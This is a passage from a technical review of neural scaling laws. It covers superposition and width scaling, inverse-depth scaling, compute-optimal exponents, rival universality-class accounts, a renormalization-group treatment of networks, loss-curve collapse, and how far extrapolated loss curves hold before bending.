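A language model has to represent far more features, such as words and concepts, than it has dimensions. If each feature is a direction in a space of m dimensions, at most m of them can be at right angles to one another. The model can represent additional features by using directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature also produces a faint signal for every feature it overlaps.

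Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a toy model to compress a list of up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then recover the list. They controlled how many features the model kept by adjusting weight decay, a training setting. With weak superposition, the model kept roughly the m most common features and ignored the others, so the loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred, as in the data-based theories. With strong superposition, it kept all the features, and the loss came from overlaps between their representations.

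Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, because a direction of length 1 has m components whose squares add up to 1 and so average 1/m. Arranging the directions carefully helps little. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the largest squared overlap must be at least 0.00098, compared with an average of 0.001 for random directions. The loss is roughly proportional to the squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m.

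Under strong superposition, the toy model had a width exponent close to 1 whether feature frequencies fell linearly, exponentially or as a power law, unless the distribution was very uneven. If the frequency of the kth feature falls as k^(−q) with q above about 1.5, the exponent rises to about 2(q − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not prove it. For tokens in real text, they found a q close to 1, well within the range where the exponent should be 1.

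They also examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between tokens' directions in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and they estimated a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 from the loss. This is close to 1, but the wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of width.

### Depth and averaging

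Each transformer layer adds a correction to the list of m numbers that represents a token. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) asked what additional layers contribute. The layers might build more abstract concepts out of simpler ones, follow a smooth path in finer steps, or all do roughly the same job, so that their errors partly cancel.

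In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers all changed the representation by similar small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens. In deeper models, each layer's change was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the depth. If layers were building concepts, a deeper model should instead keep the early steps of a shallower one and add new steps after them. The changes made by successive layers were also only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the representation following a smooth path through the layers.

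If ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead followed a smooth path, each step would have an error of about 1/ℓ². If these ℓ errors were independent, they would add up to about √ℓ/ℓ², or ℓ^(−3/2), and the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³.

To check these predictions, the team trained students with 6 to 48 layers to imitate 128-layer teachers. When the teacher's layers were independent, the depth exponent was close to 1. When the layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose from about 1 to about 3 during training. But smooth teachers with sharply peaked outputs also gave an exponent near 1, because their students had not finished learning. The inverse-depth law in real models could in principle have the same cause. Liu and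 colleagues consider averaging more likely, but say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

### From three terms to a law for compute

A transformer has about 12m² parameters per layer, so N ≈ 12m²ℓ. If N is fixed, making the model 1 percent wider means giving up about 2 percent of its layers. This lowers the width term by 1 percent and raises the depth term by 2 percent. At the best shape the two effects cancel, so the width term is twice the depth term. The best ratio of width to depth is then the same at every size, and both dimensions grow as N^(1/3):

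c₂/m + c₃/ℓ ∝ N^(−1/3)

The data term, which Liu and Gore substitute for the time term, falls as D^(−1/3). Because compute is about 6ND, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent fewer tokens. The best split therefore makes the data term equal to the width and depth terms combined, and N and D both grow as C^(1/2):

excess loss ∝ (C^(1/2))^(−1/3) = C^(−1/6)

Halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute, with eight times the parameters and eight times the tokens. The published Chinchilla constants give a factor of 91, and the refitted ones give 49. At the optimum, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1.

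We can check this ratio against Chinchilla, which has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, using the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to the reconstructed data.

| Term | Calculation | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | | 1.785 |
| Data | 1,084 / (1.4 trillion)^(1/3) | 0.097 |
| Width | 381 / 8,192 | 0.047 |
| Depth | 2.98 / 80 | 0.037 |
| Total | | 1.966 |

The total agrees with the 1.97 from the refitted Chinchilla formula. The width term is only 1.25 times the depth term, so by this theory Chinchilla is somewhat too wide. With the same number of parameters, the best shape would be about 7,000 wide and 110 layers deep, but it would lower the loss by only 0.002 nats. This explains why Kaplan and colleagues could vary the shape of their models widely with little effect.

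### How closely the exponents fit

In their main fits, Liu and Gore fix the exponents at their theoretical values and adjust only the coefficients and the floor. A good fit shows that these exponents are compatible with the data, but others might fit just as well. Their supplementary fits, which leave the exponents free, are a better test. These include fits to data from Farseer, a set of models that another group designed and trained.

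| Models | Resource | Predicted exponent | Freely fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four models | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

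The agreement is impressive for a theory with no adjustable constant in its exponents, although Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction and Farseer's parameter exponent is about three below. The discrepancy is modest in practice. Farseer's two exponents imply that halving the excess loss takes about 73 times the compute, compared with the predicted 64.

The fitted exponents depend on the choice of runs more than the stated errors suggest. Because the theory covers only well-trained models, Liu and Gore dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the fewest tokens and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, a fifth of the Farseer set. They chose the cutoffs that minimized the uncertainty of the fitted constants, without independently measuring where the theory should begin to apply. In the paper on depth, Liu and colleagues used about 200 of the Chinchilla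 runs and got a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, which differs from 0.34 by more than the errors can account for.

The evidence for separate width and depth laws is weaker. Liu and Gore had only six Pythia models from which to estimate two coefficients and a floor. Farseer's models keep width proportional to depth, so no fit can separate the two effects. The remaining evidence comes from Chinchilla, where the uncertainty in the depth exponent is large. The Chinchilla fit rules out 3, the value for a smooth path, but not values such as 0.7 or 1.3.

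Coefficients can also be uncertain when the exponents are fixed. Liu and Gore calculate a best ratio for Chinchilla of 36 tokens per parameter, with an error of about 2, from the fit with separate width and depth terms. Their simpler fit to the same runs, which uses only N and D, implies about 24. The ratio depends on the cube of the coefficients, so a 14 percent difference in one of them changes the ratio by half.

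Liu and Gore describe the whole proposal as a hypothesis that needs more work to verify.

### Power laws without power-law data

*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, by Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, independently supports one part of this view. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next position of a walker moving along randomly chosen links in a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 random links. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law, yet the loss fell as a power of both model size and data. An exponential curve fitted much worse, with a squared error about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data.

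This shows that a power law in the loss does not require one in the data, but it does not support the particular exponents of Liu and Gore. The size exponent was 1.03 and the data exponent 0.75 on the large network, and they were 0.67 and 0.68 on a smaller network of 1,000 points. The softmax argument may not apply to the large network, because it assumes that one option usually stands out, and each point there has about 13 equally likely successors. In that case, some other mechanism must be producing the power law.

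The same team also trained models on artificial text of increasing realism. In the simplest text, each token depended only on the previous one, while more realistic text came from small transformers trained on web pages. As the text became more realistic, the size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.50, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. A generic mechanism should produce a stable data exponent, although the value here is not 1/3. The change in the size exponent is harder to reconcile with the view that data affect only coefficients.

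Their two-layer models of natural text are a further difficulty for the inverse-width law. At fixed depth, parameters grow at most as the square of the width, so the law implies a size exponent of at least 0.5. The average exponent was 0.35 in a standard training setup and about 0.5 in a different one. Liu and Gore can answer that their formula applies only to large, well-trained models, but then we need to know how large a model must be for it to apply.

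### Designs that may change the slope

Liu and Gore accept that other mechanisms could produce other exponents. As preliminary evidence, they cite *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose toy model has a training-time exponent of about 1 under superposition, whatever the statistics of the data. But they expect most changes to the transformer, such as looping it so that the same layers are applied several times, to leave the exponents unchanged.

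Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that some design changes do affect the exponent. One of their designs adds layers partway through training. Another normalizes the model's internal representation between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier version of it. They worked out the best way to scale each design separately, so that poor tuning of the standard transformer would not create a false difference.

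At 10^20 FLOPs, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the same loss. At 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest budget in the fit, the factor was 1.8. The factor would have stayed constant if both designs had the same exponent and floor. An exponent only about 5 percent higher would produce this increase, so small errors in the fit could matter. However, a large model at the higher budget matched its predicted loss. Chen and colleagues project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs.

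They attribute the gain to better use of depth. The paper on inverse depth scaling had suggested that models could become more efficient if their layers did more than average out errors, so the new designs may have changed the mechanism that sets the exponent. But the hypothesis is testable only if its proponents say before an experiment which changes to a transformer will preserve the mechanisms.

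### What carries over to a new model

If Liu and Gore are right, a developer with a new transformer does not have to estimate its exponent from scratch. Extrapolation would then be much less ambiguous, because an error in the exponent could no longer offset an error in the floor. In the earlier example with three pilot runs, a wrong guess at the floor made the forecast about 0.05 nats too low. Setting the exponent to 1/6 and fitting only the floor reduces the error to about 0.01 nats.

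Some practical evidence supports this approach. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work by Volkova and colleagues, who compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters. Their extrapolations became more stable when they gave every optimizer the same exponents and fitted only how efficiently each one used its resources. Fixing the exponents is useful only if the chosen values are nearly right. A developer whose design has a steeper curve than the fixed exponents imply would underestimate its advantage at large scale.

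On this view, progress in training methods comes mainly from lower coefficients, which developers have to measure for each new recipe. Small reductions in the coefficient save a lot of compute because the compute exponent is so low. A 10 percent reduction lowers the loss as much as using 1.9 times the compute. If the floor and exponent were unchanged, the 50-fold saving that Magic reported would correspond to a coefficient about 48 percent lower, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the exponent alone.

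Liu and Gore also argue that the number of training steps limits pre-training more than the supply of new text does. Once a dataset is varied enough, they expect further steps on the same text to keep lowering the loss. If so, a shortage of new text would not by itself end the trend. The main reason to doubt this is overfitting, and Chen and colleagues note that repeated tokens help less than fresh ones.

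Under these mechanisms, the time term should fall faster than a power law once a model's predictions become nearly as sharp as the text allows, and the width term should do the same once a model has almost as many dimensions as features. The papers do not estimate how much compute it would take to reach either point.

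## Whether neural networks form universality classes in the physicist's sense

Cagnetta et al. and Liu and Gore both borrow the term "universality class" from physics but use it differently. In physics, a class is a set of systems that share critical exponents even though they differ in almost everything else. Neural networks can differ in architecture and training data, and the two groups disagree about whether the exponents should stay the same when the data changes.

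### Two meanings of one term

Cagnetta and colleagues treat a class as a set of architectures that quickly learn to use nearby words, so their loss depends on how far back in the text they can find usable correlations. Members of a class share an exponent on any given dataset, though their coefficients may differ a lot, and the shared exponent changes with the dataset. The team's transformers belong to this class. State-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward, may belong too, and perhaps even convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position. Shallow networks and methods with fixed features probably fall outside it and have much worse exponents. There could also be a better class, since convolutional networks outperform transformers on some artificial languages.

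Liu and Gore define the class by a set of exponents, which are 1/3 for training time, 1 for width and 1 for depth. The architecture and the data can vary widely without changing these values.

Physicists also accept that some changes alter the exponents, such as going from three dimensions to two, though replacing water with carbon dioxide does not. The two groups disagree about what corresponds to dimension in a network. Cagnetta and colleagues point to the rates at which correlations and entropy fall with distance in the text. These rates can take any value, so every corpus could have its own exponent. A physicist would probably call this a continuous family of classes, like the Lévy stable laws, which have a different member for each rate of tail decay. Liu and Gore's usage is closer to the standard one, because in their theory a few broad features, such as softmax and sharply peaked predictions,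 fix the exponents, and everything else affects only the coefficients.

The difference matters to anyone deciding how much data to buy.

| Data exponent | Where it comes from | Data needed to halve the excess loss | Data needed to quarter it | Excess loss left after 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | Softmax, for any text | 8 times | 64 times | 10% |
| 0.185 | Statistics of TinyStories | 42 times | 1,800 times | 28% |
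| 0.141 | Statistics of WikiText | 136 times | 18,600 times | 38% |

### How much of the conflict is real

Part of the gap may come from how the two groups measure the slope. Liu and Gore fit the excess loss, while Cagnetta and colleagues fit straight lines to the total loss, and any floor makes those lines flatter. If the excess loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 and the floor is 1.8, the slope of the total loss is about 0.14 when the loss is 3.1. A straight line fitted to the total loss could therefore give the WikiText value even if the excess loss followed the one-third law.

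The floor also flattens the measured entropy curve, so the match between the predicted and fitted slopes does not settle the question. Someone would have to estimate the floor independently, subtract it from both curves and compare the slopes again.

The two theories also concern different resources. Cagnetta and colleagues vary the amount of distinct text and try to ensure that neither compute nor model size limits the loss. Liu and Gore's basic variable is training time. Both laws could therefore hold at once, and the shallower one would eventually dominate. If the two contributions to the loss start equal, then after 1,000 times as much data and training, the softmax contribution makes up about a fifth of what remains.

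### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that the theories could also be reconciled if each describes a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat and softmax has little effect on how fast it learns, so the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked, softmax becomes strongly nonlinear, and the one-third law applies.

The scale of the experiments fits this idea. WikiText contains roughly 100 million words. When fitting the Pythia models, Liu and Gore omit only the first one or two of 13 saved copies, and the first copy had already trained on about 260 million tokens. The WikiText experiments therefore stopped at about the point where the one-third law is supposed to begin.

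However, the proposal requires the loss curve to steepen from a slope of about 0.14 to 0.33. When two limits each add a term to the loss, the curve can only become shallower. It could steepen only if the limit from the data disappeared as predictions sharpened, and Liu and Gore do not explain why that would happen.

A model trained for a long time on little text can end up with very confident predictions, unlike a model early in training. If the changeover depends on confidence, it should follow the sharpness of the model's scores more closely than the number of distinct tokens.

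### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test is to change the correlations in a corpus while keeping the architecture fixed. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that researchers can build artificial languages in which the entropy and correlation exponents vary independently. Suppose one such language has WikiText's entropy exponent of 0.265, but its correlations fall with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 0.94. The predicted data exponent is 0.265/(2 × 1.5), or 0.088. With 100 times as much data, the excess loss should fall to 67 percent of its starting value, compared with 52 percent for the original correlations. Under the one-third law, it should fall to 22 percent in both cases. These differences should be large enough to detect without an enormous training run.

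*On the origin of neural scaling laws* comes closest to this experiment by training models on artificial texts of increasing realism. In the simplest of them, correlations decay exponentially with distance, and a longer context adds no information. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues needs a power law, which this text lacks, but two-layer transformers still had a data exponent of 0.55, compared with about 0.5 on real text. Removing nearly all the long-range structure of language therefore hardly changed the exponent. For random walks on a network, making some links more likely than others also had little effect, changing the data exponent from 0.749 to 0.741.

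Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fall outside their class, so this stability is only weak evidence against their theory. A two-layer model that sees only 50 tokens at a time may never reach the regime the theory describes. Repeating the experiment with deeper models would be much more informative.

The other test is to train past the predicted changeover. Researchers would choose a corpus with known statistics, keep adding fresh text and check whether the slope steepens to 1/3 as the model's scores spread out. WikiText's correlations change beyond about 32 tokens, which could also bend the loss curve. Limiting some models to 16 tokens of context would help separate the two causes, because these models would never reach the change in correlations but their predictions could still sharpen. If their excess loss also steepened to 1/3, softmax would be the better explanation.

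### A renormalization group for networks

Finding the same exponents in different networks would still not explain why the networks' details are unimportant. The renormalization group provides that explanation for fluids and magnets. In October 2025, Peraza Coppola and colleagues published the most literal attempt to apply it to neural networks.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues start with an extremely wide network that minimizes squared error. Noise during training and a penalty on large weights limit how closely it fits the training data, and a constant κ sets the strength of both. Across many training runs, the network's outputs form a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel describes how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together, and its modes are independent patterns of output across the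 data. They number the modes from strongest to weakest and assume that the strength of mode k falls as k^(−(1+a)), much like the spectrum of variation in images or text.

With D training examples, the network learns this fraction of each mode:

fraction learned = strength / (strength + κ/D)

If the strongest mode has strength 1, a is 0.2 and κ is 4, a network trained on 1,000 examples learns 94 percent of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 6 percent of mode 1,000.

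The coarse-graining step removes the weakest modes by averaging over all the values they could take, so they affect the rest only through changed constants. The rescaling step renumbers the remaining modes so that the last one has the same number as before, and adjusts the size of the outputs to match. The two steps repeat until only learnable modes are left. If each round removes the weaker half of the modes, it multiplies D/κ, the ratio of data to noise, by 2^(1+a), or 2.3 in this example. Because this ratio grows, it is a relevant quantity, like the distance from a magnet's critical temperature.

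The fixed point is a Gaussian process whose modes do not interact. Real networks depart from it because they have finite width or use a different loss. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent these departures with a small term that depends on the fourth power of the network's error.

In a magnet, each step multiplies such a term by a fixed power of the change in scale, and physicists call the exponent the term's scaling dimension. The term in the network has no single scaling dimension, because it links separate, countable modes in pairs and because a network lacks the symmetry that makes a uniform magnet look the same from every point. Some of the term's effects therefore grow faster than others, so the theory replaces the scaling dimension with a scaling interval, a range that covers all of them. In the simplest case, with a equal to 0.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so removing half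 the modes multiplies the effects by between 2.6 and 5.3. The whole interval is above zero, so the term is clearly relevant.

Here coarse-graining magnifies the differences between networks, which is almost the opposite of the central limit theorem, where each round makes different distributions more alike. The networks become more alike only as data increase, because a network with more examples can learn more modes. That leaves fewer modes to remove, so the fourth-power term grows less.

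The convergence can be very slow. In the paper's main numerical example, the loss of the Gaussian process eventually falls as D^(−1/6), and the largest correction falls as D^(−1/3). The ratio of the correction to the loss therefore falls only as D^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that deviations may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

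They also tested whether the procedure correctly relates systems of different sizes. They simulated one system with 1,000 examples and another with 500, and with the same settings the smaller system had larger errors. They then changed the smaller system's noise and fourth-power term by the amounts calculated from the theory, and its errors matched those of the larger system on the modes they shared.

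### What the calculation leaves out

This is a real renormalization calculation, but it applies only to weakly nonlinear networks with regularization so strong that the training and test errors are the same. Language models that use softmax to make confident predictions are far from these conditions, so we cannot use this theory to establish whether softmax determines their exponents.

Its own exponents depend on how quickly the strengths of the modes and of the target fall, which it takes as given. In this respect it is closer to Cagnetta and colleagues than to Liu and Gore. It also has no equivalent of the non-Gaussian fixed point behind water's exponent of 0.326. Physicists can find that fixed point because each step applies the same rule. In the network, the rule changes with the scale, so there is no such fixed point in the usual sense.

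A more basic problem is the choice of scale. In a magnet, scale means distance, and physicists have a standard way to average over neighbouring atoms. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning has no precise or standard notion of scale for data or models. They define scale by the strength of kernel modes. For text, one could instead use the distance between words or the rarity of a skill, and these choices might not lead to the same classes.

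### What a collapse of loss curves shows

Physicists also look for universality by rescaling measurements from different systems and checking whether they fall on one curve, as Guggenheim did with the densities of fluids. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the loss curves of models of different sizes almost coincide when rescaled. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on small images or records of chess games, and gave each model roughly the best amount of data for its size. They then subtracted the floor from each loss curve, divided the excess loss by its final value and measured progress as a fraction of the whole run.

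When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the curves matched even more closely. For up to the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different models varied less than a single model's unscaled excess loss did between random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse, and it is possible because random fluctuations late in a run also affect its final loss, so dividing by the final loss cancels much of the noise.

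A collapse across model sizes follows from the Chinchilla formula whatever its exponents are. When a developer splits compute in the best way, the data term at the end of training is α/β times the parameter term. At an earlier point, after a fraction x of the run, the data term is larger by a factor of x^(−β) and the parameter term is the same. Therefore

excess loss / final excess loss = ((α/β) × x^(−β) + 1) / (α/β + 1)

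This formula doesn't include the model's size or the coefficients. After an eighth of its training, every model has 1.5 times its final excess loss if both exponents are 1/3, and 1.24 times if the data exponent is 0.141 instead. The curves collapse in both cases, so we can't tell from the collapse which theory is right. The shape of the shared curve could help, but only if the learning rate is constant, because changes in the learning rate bend the curve.

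The collapse is still useful to a forecaster. Qiu and colleagues prove that it can occur only if the lowest excess loss for each compute budget follows a power law. The curves also fail to collapse if the estimated floor is badly wrong, so a good collapse supports that estimate. A failed collapse can also reveal poor tuning. In one experiment with simpler networks, the team used the same learning rate at every width instead of adjusting it, and the rescaled curves separated even among small models whose final losses were nearly identical. A developer could use this check to catch the kind of tuning error that helped distort the estimates of Kaplan and colleagues.

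But a collapse across sizes is not evidence that different datasets belong to one class. Its closest counterpart in physics is a collapse across magnets identical except for their size. Qiu and colleagues note that different datasets, architectures and training algorithms give different shared curves. This is a problem for Liu and Gore's account, in which the coefficients cancel, so models with the same exponents and a constant learning rate should all follow the same rescaled curve, whatever their data.

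The chess models allow a more specific check. They all have three layers, so only their width grows, and Liu and Gore's inverse-width law gives a parameter exponent of 1/2. Combined with a data exponent of 1/3, this predicts that the best number of tokens grows as N^1.5, or about 23-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Qiu and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.02, which gives about 8-fold growth. However, a theory about large language models may not apply to small chess models.

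The other collapses have similar limits. Liu and colleagues' collapse for Pythia uses a separately fitted constant for each model, which makes agreement easier to achieve. Cagnetta and colleagues' collapse is more demanding, but it connects predictions from different context lengths within one corpus. None of these results puts different datasets on a single curve after rescaling, as Guggenheim's plot did for different fluids.

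### Scoring the comparison

Neural networks do best on the first of the four criteria, deriving the exponent from independent measurements. The two rival groups' theories each derive an exponent without fitting it to a loss curve. But physicists agree on which features determine a fluid's exponent, whereas these theories use different features and can give very different exponents for the same corpus.

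The weakest part of the comparison is the explanation of why details do not matter. The softmax argument shows why most details of the score distribution drop out, since only near-ties contribute to the remaining loss, but it does not cover the rest of a transformer. Peraza Coppola and colleagues calculate what happens to a network's details, but in their theory coarse-graining magnifies the main detail rather than shrinking it.

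Both rival theories suggest where their laws should stop holding, which partly meets the criterion of a stated range. But nobody has located the proposed changeover from one law to the other in a real training run, so a developer cannot tell which exponent should apply to the next model.

Experiments that change the corpus or the architecture give conflicting evidence. Changing the corpus moved the slope in roughly the predicted direction for Cagnetta and colleagues' transformers, but hardly affected the data exponent of the two-layer models. Chen and colleagues found that changing the architecture, by adding layers during training, can also alter the slope. There is good evidence that models of different sizes in one family follow a common law, which supports extrapolating from small models to larger ones. Researchers have not yet established a universality class that would justify applying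 an exponent from one corpus to another, so a developer who changes the training text should measure the slope again.

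## How far fitted loss curves have held and where they have bent

Fitted loss curves have held over increases in compute of 100 to 300 times. They have also bent, for several unrelated reasons.

### Forecasts that held

*Predict before you train* reports one of the clearest successes, a forecast for particle-physics models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce.

| Parameters | Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
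|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The error did not grow with distance, and the worst prediction was for the smallest of the five models. Predicting the improvement between models is a harder test. The team forecast that loss would fall by 0.024 from the smallest model to the largest, and it fell by 0.028.

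Small percentage errors are easier to achieve here because the loss changes slowly. The fitted data exponent is only 0.059, so halving the data term would take over 100,000 times as many jets.

The forecast succeeded even though the fit left some constants almost undetermined. The parameter exponent could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.29, and the floor from 0 to 0.2. Consider two curves with floors of 0 and 0.2, and exponents set so that the curves have the same height and slope at 60 million jets. Their forecasts differ by only 0.006 at 3 billion jets, roughly what the largest model processed. At 10,000 times that many jets, they differ by 0.04, more than the total improvement across the five models.

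For language models, the forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi were similarly accurate. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared several formulas on five language models, fitting each to the losses from smaller training sets to predict the losses from larger ones. A power law without a floor missed by 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Adding a floor reduced the errors to between 0.03 and 0.17 percent, and the paper's own, more flexible formula had errors of 0.04 to 0.10 percent. So for the loss of an ordinary language model, a power law with a floor leaves little room for improvement. Its errors were larger on five translation models, at 1 to 6 percent.

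### How error grows with distance

The refitted Chinchilla data exponent has a standard error of 0.02. An error of that size in a compute exponent changes the predicted excess loss by a factor of 1.15 over three orders of magnitude of compute and 1.32 over six. With the published Chinchilla constants, these errors are equivalent to misjudging the compute needed for a given loss by factors of about 2.5 and 6.

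Noise in the pilot runs also matters more at a distance. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, use the standard formula for the uncertainty of a fitted straight line to put intervals around their forecasts. With one input and n pilot runs, it is

standard error at x = σ × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

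Here x is the logarithm of compute, x̄ is its average over the pilot runs, and σ is the noise in a single run. For five runs spaced evenly in x over a hundredfold range of compute, the standard error at 1,000 times the compute of the largest run is 3.3 times the standard error at the largest run. At a million times the compute, it is 5.7 times as large.

Many forecasts have no such interval. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods produce only a single best curve. Even a correct interval covers only noise and assumes that the curve keeps its form up to the target, but in long extrapolations a break in the curve is a greater risk than noise.

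### Floors, repeated data and poor tuning

Loss curves bend most predictably as they approach their floor, but it is hard to know how close the floor is. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to predict how a robot's camera views would change after a series of actions. They fitted two curves, both of which gave an error of about 0.20 on simulated scenes at 10^22 FLOPs. A plain power law put the floor at 0.075, so more compute could in principle remove over 60 percent of the error. A curve with a changing exponent put the floor at 0.171, leaving only about 16 percent to remove. The second curve predicted the larger models better, and the team concluded that its models were close to saturation.

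Curves also bend when developers run out of fresh data and repeat what they have. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023 that repeated tokens lose value exponentially. In the version that Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, use for comparison, the effective amount of data is

U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R/r))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and r is a fitted constant. If r is 15, four passes count as 3.7U tokens of fresh text, 40 passes count as about 15U, and no number of passes counts as more than 16U. The loss therefore levels off well above its floor. In practice it can even rise, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it. The formula cannot describe that rise, because its effective amount of data never falls. Moderate repetition may do little harm. The larger particle-physics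 models made about 2.8 passes over their data, while the pilot runs made less than one, and the forecast still held.

Poor tuning can produce a bend unrelated to the limits of the model or the data. Zhao and Ren show that keeping a setting fixed raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of its distance from the best setting. Suppose the best learning rate drifts steadily with each tenfold increase in scale. If a rate tuned on the pilot runs adds 0.002 nats of loss at 10 times their scale, it adds 0.018 at 1,000 times and 0.072 at a million times. The added loss is easy to miss at first and later looks like a failure of the scaling law. Retuning the largest run the budget allows is a simple check, because a bend caused by tuning should disappear.

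### When one power law gives way to another

If the loss is a sum of several power laws, the curve will bend even when every run is perfectly tuned. Zhao and Ren analyse this kind of curvature, which disappears only as scale goes to infinity, in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*.

Suppose a model is trained on two sources of text in fixed proportions. At a billion tokens, code contributes 0.3 nats of excess loss, falling with an exponent of 0.4, and web pages contribute 0.1 nats, falling with an exponent of 0.2.

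| Tokens | Excess from code | Excess from web pages | Total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 10 billion | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.183 | 0.33 |
| 243 billion | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.30 |
| 1 trillion | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

The local exponent is an average of 0.4 and 0.2, weighted by how much each source contributes. It falls as the data grows because the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster. Its rate of decline with respect to the natural logarithm of the data equals the weighted variance of the exponents. Extending the initial slope of 0.35 to a trillion tokens gives a predicted excess of 0.036 instead of 0.044.

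The same effect changes the best way to divide compute between model size and data. If the data sources have different exponents, the overall data exponent falls with scale, and a growing share of each increase in compute should go to data. If the model-size term is a sum of power laws, the growing share should go to parameters instead. The exponent for the best model size may therefore change with scale, so two careful teams working at different scales could correctly measure different values.

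For model size, Zhao and Ren start from a spectrum of patterns like those in the data-based theories. They assume that the strengths of the patterns follow a power law with a small correction, and that a network only partly learns the patterns near the limit of its capacity. The excess loss is then

A₀ / N^α × (1 + g / N^p − h / N^q)

where g, h, p and q are positive. The g term comes from the correction to the spectrum and the h term from the gradual limit on what the network can learn. Both fade as N grows. When q is greater than p, the local slope is too shallow for very small models, rises above α for larger ones and then settles back towards it. Pilot runs in the middle stretch would give an exponent that is too high and a forecast that is too optimistic.

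Pilot runs rarely determine this many constants, so Zhao and Ren prefer to fit a single power law with a floor. They get starting values for the fit from the differences between successive losses, which do not depend on the floor. The three pilot runs in the earlier example had losses of 2.49, 2.25 and 2.08, each with ten times the compute of the last. The differences are 0.24 and 0.17, and log₁₀(0.24/0.17) gives the true exponent, 0.15. However, this method is still sensitive to noise. If the middle loss were measured 0.01 too high, the estimated exponent would be 0.11.

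Zhao and Ren tested parts of the analysis on public training runs. On the Chinchilla data, their corrected exponents removed 57 to 76 percent of the excess loss caused by using a naive estimate to divide large compute budgets. On RegMix, a set of runs with mixtures of 17 text sources, their method reduced the error in predicting from one scale to another by up to 59 percent. They also used models with 1 million parameters to identify the mixture that was best at 1 billion.

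### The broken neural scaling law

Astrophysicists often describe measurements with several power laws joined by smooth bends. Inspired by this, Caballero and colleagues proposed a general formula for curves with any number of breaks. With the symbols for the floor and coefficient used so far, it is

L = E + A × X^(−c₀) × (1 + (X/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × … × (1 + (X/dₙ)^(1/fₙ))^(−cₙfₙ)

E is the floor, A is the coefficient and c₀ is the exponent of the first stretch. Each of the n breaks adds one bracket with three constants: d is the scale at which the break occurs, c is the change in the exponent, and f sets how gradual the change is. The bracket is close to 1 when X is far below d, so it has almost no effect there, and approaches (X/d)^(−c) when X is far above d. The exponent after the first break is therefore c₀ + c₁. A negative c makes the curve shallower and can make the loss rise, as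 in double descent, where results temporarily get worse as the model or dataset grows.

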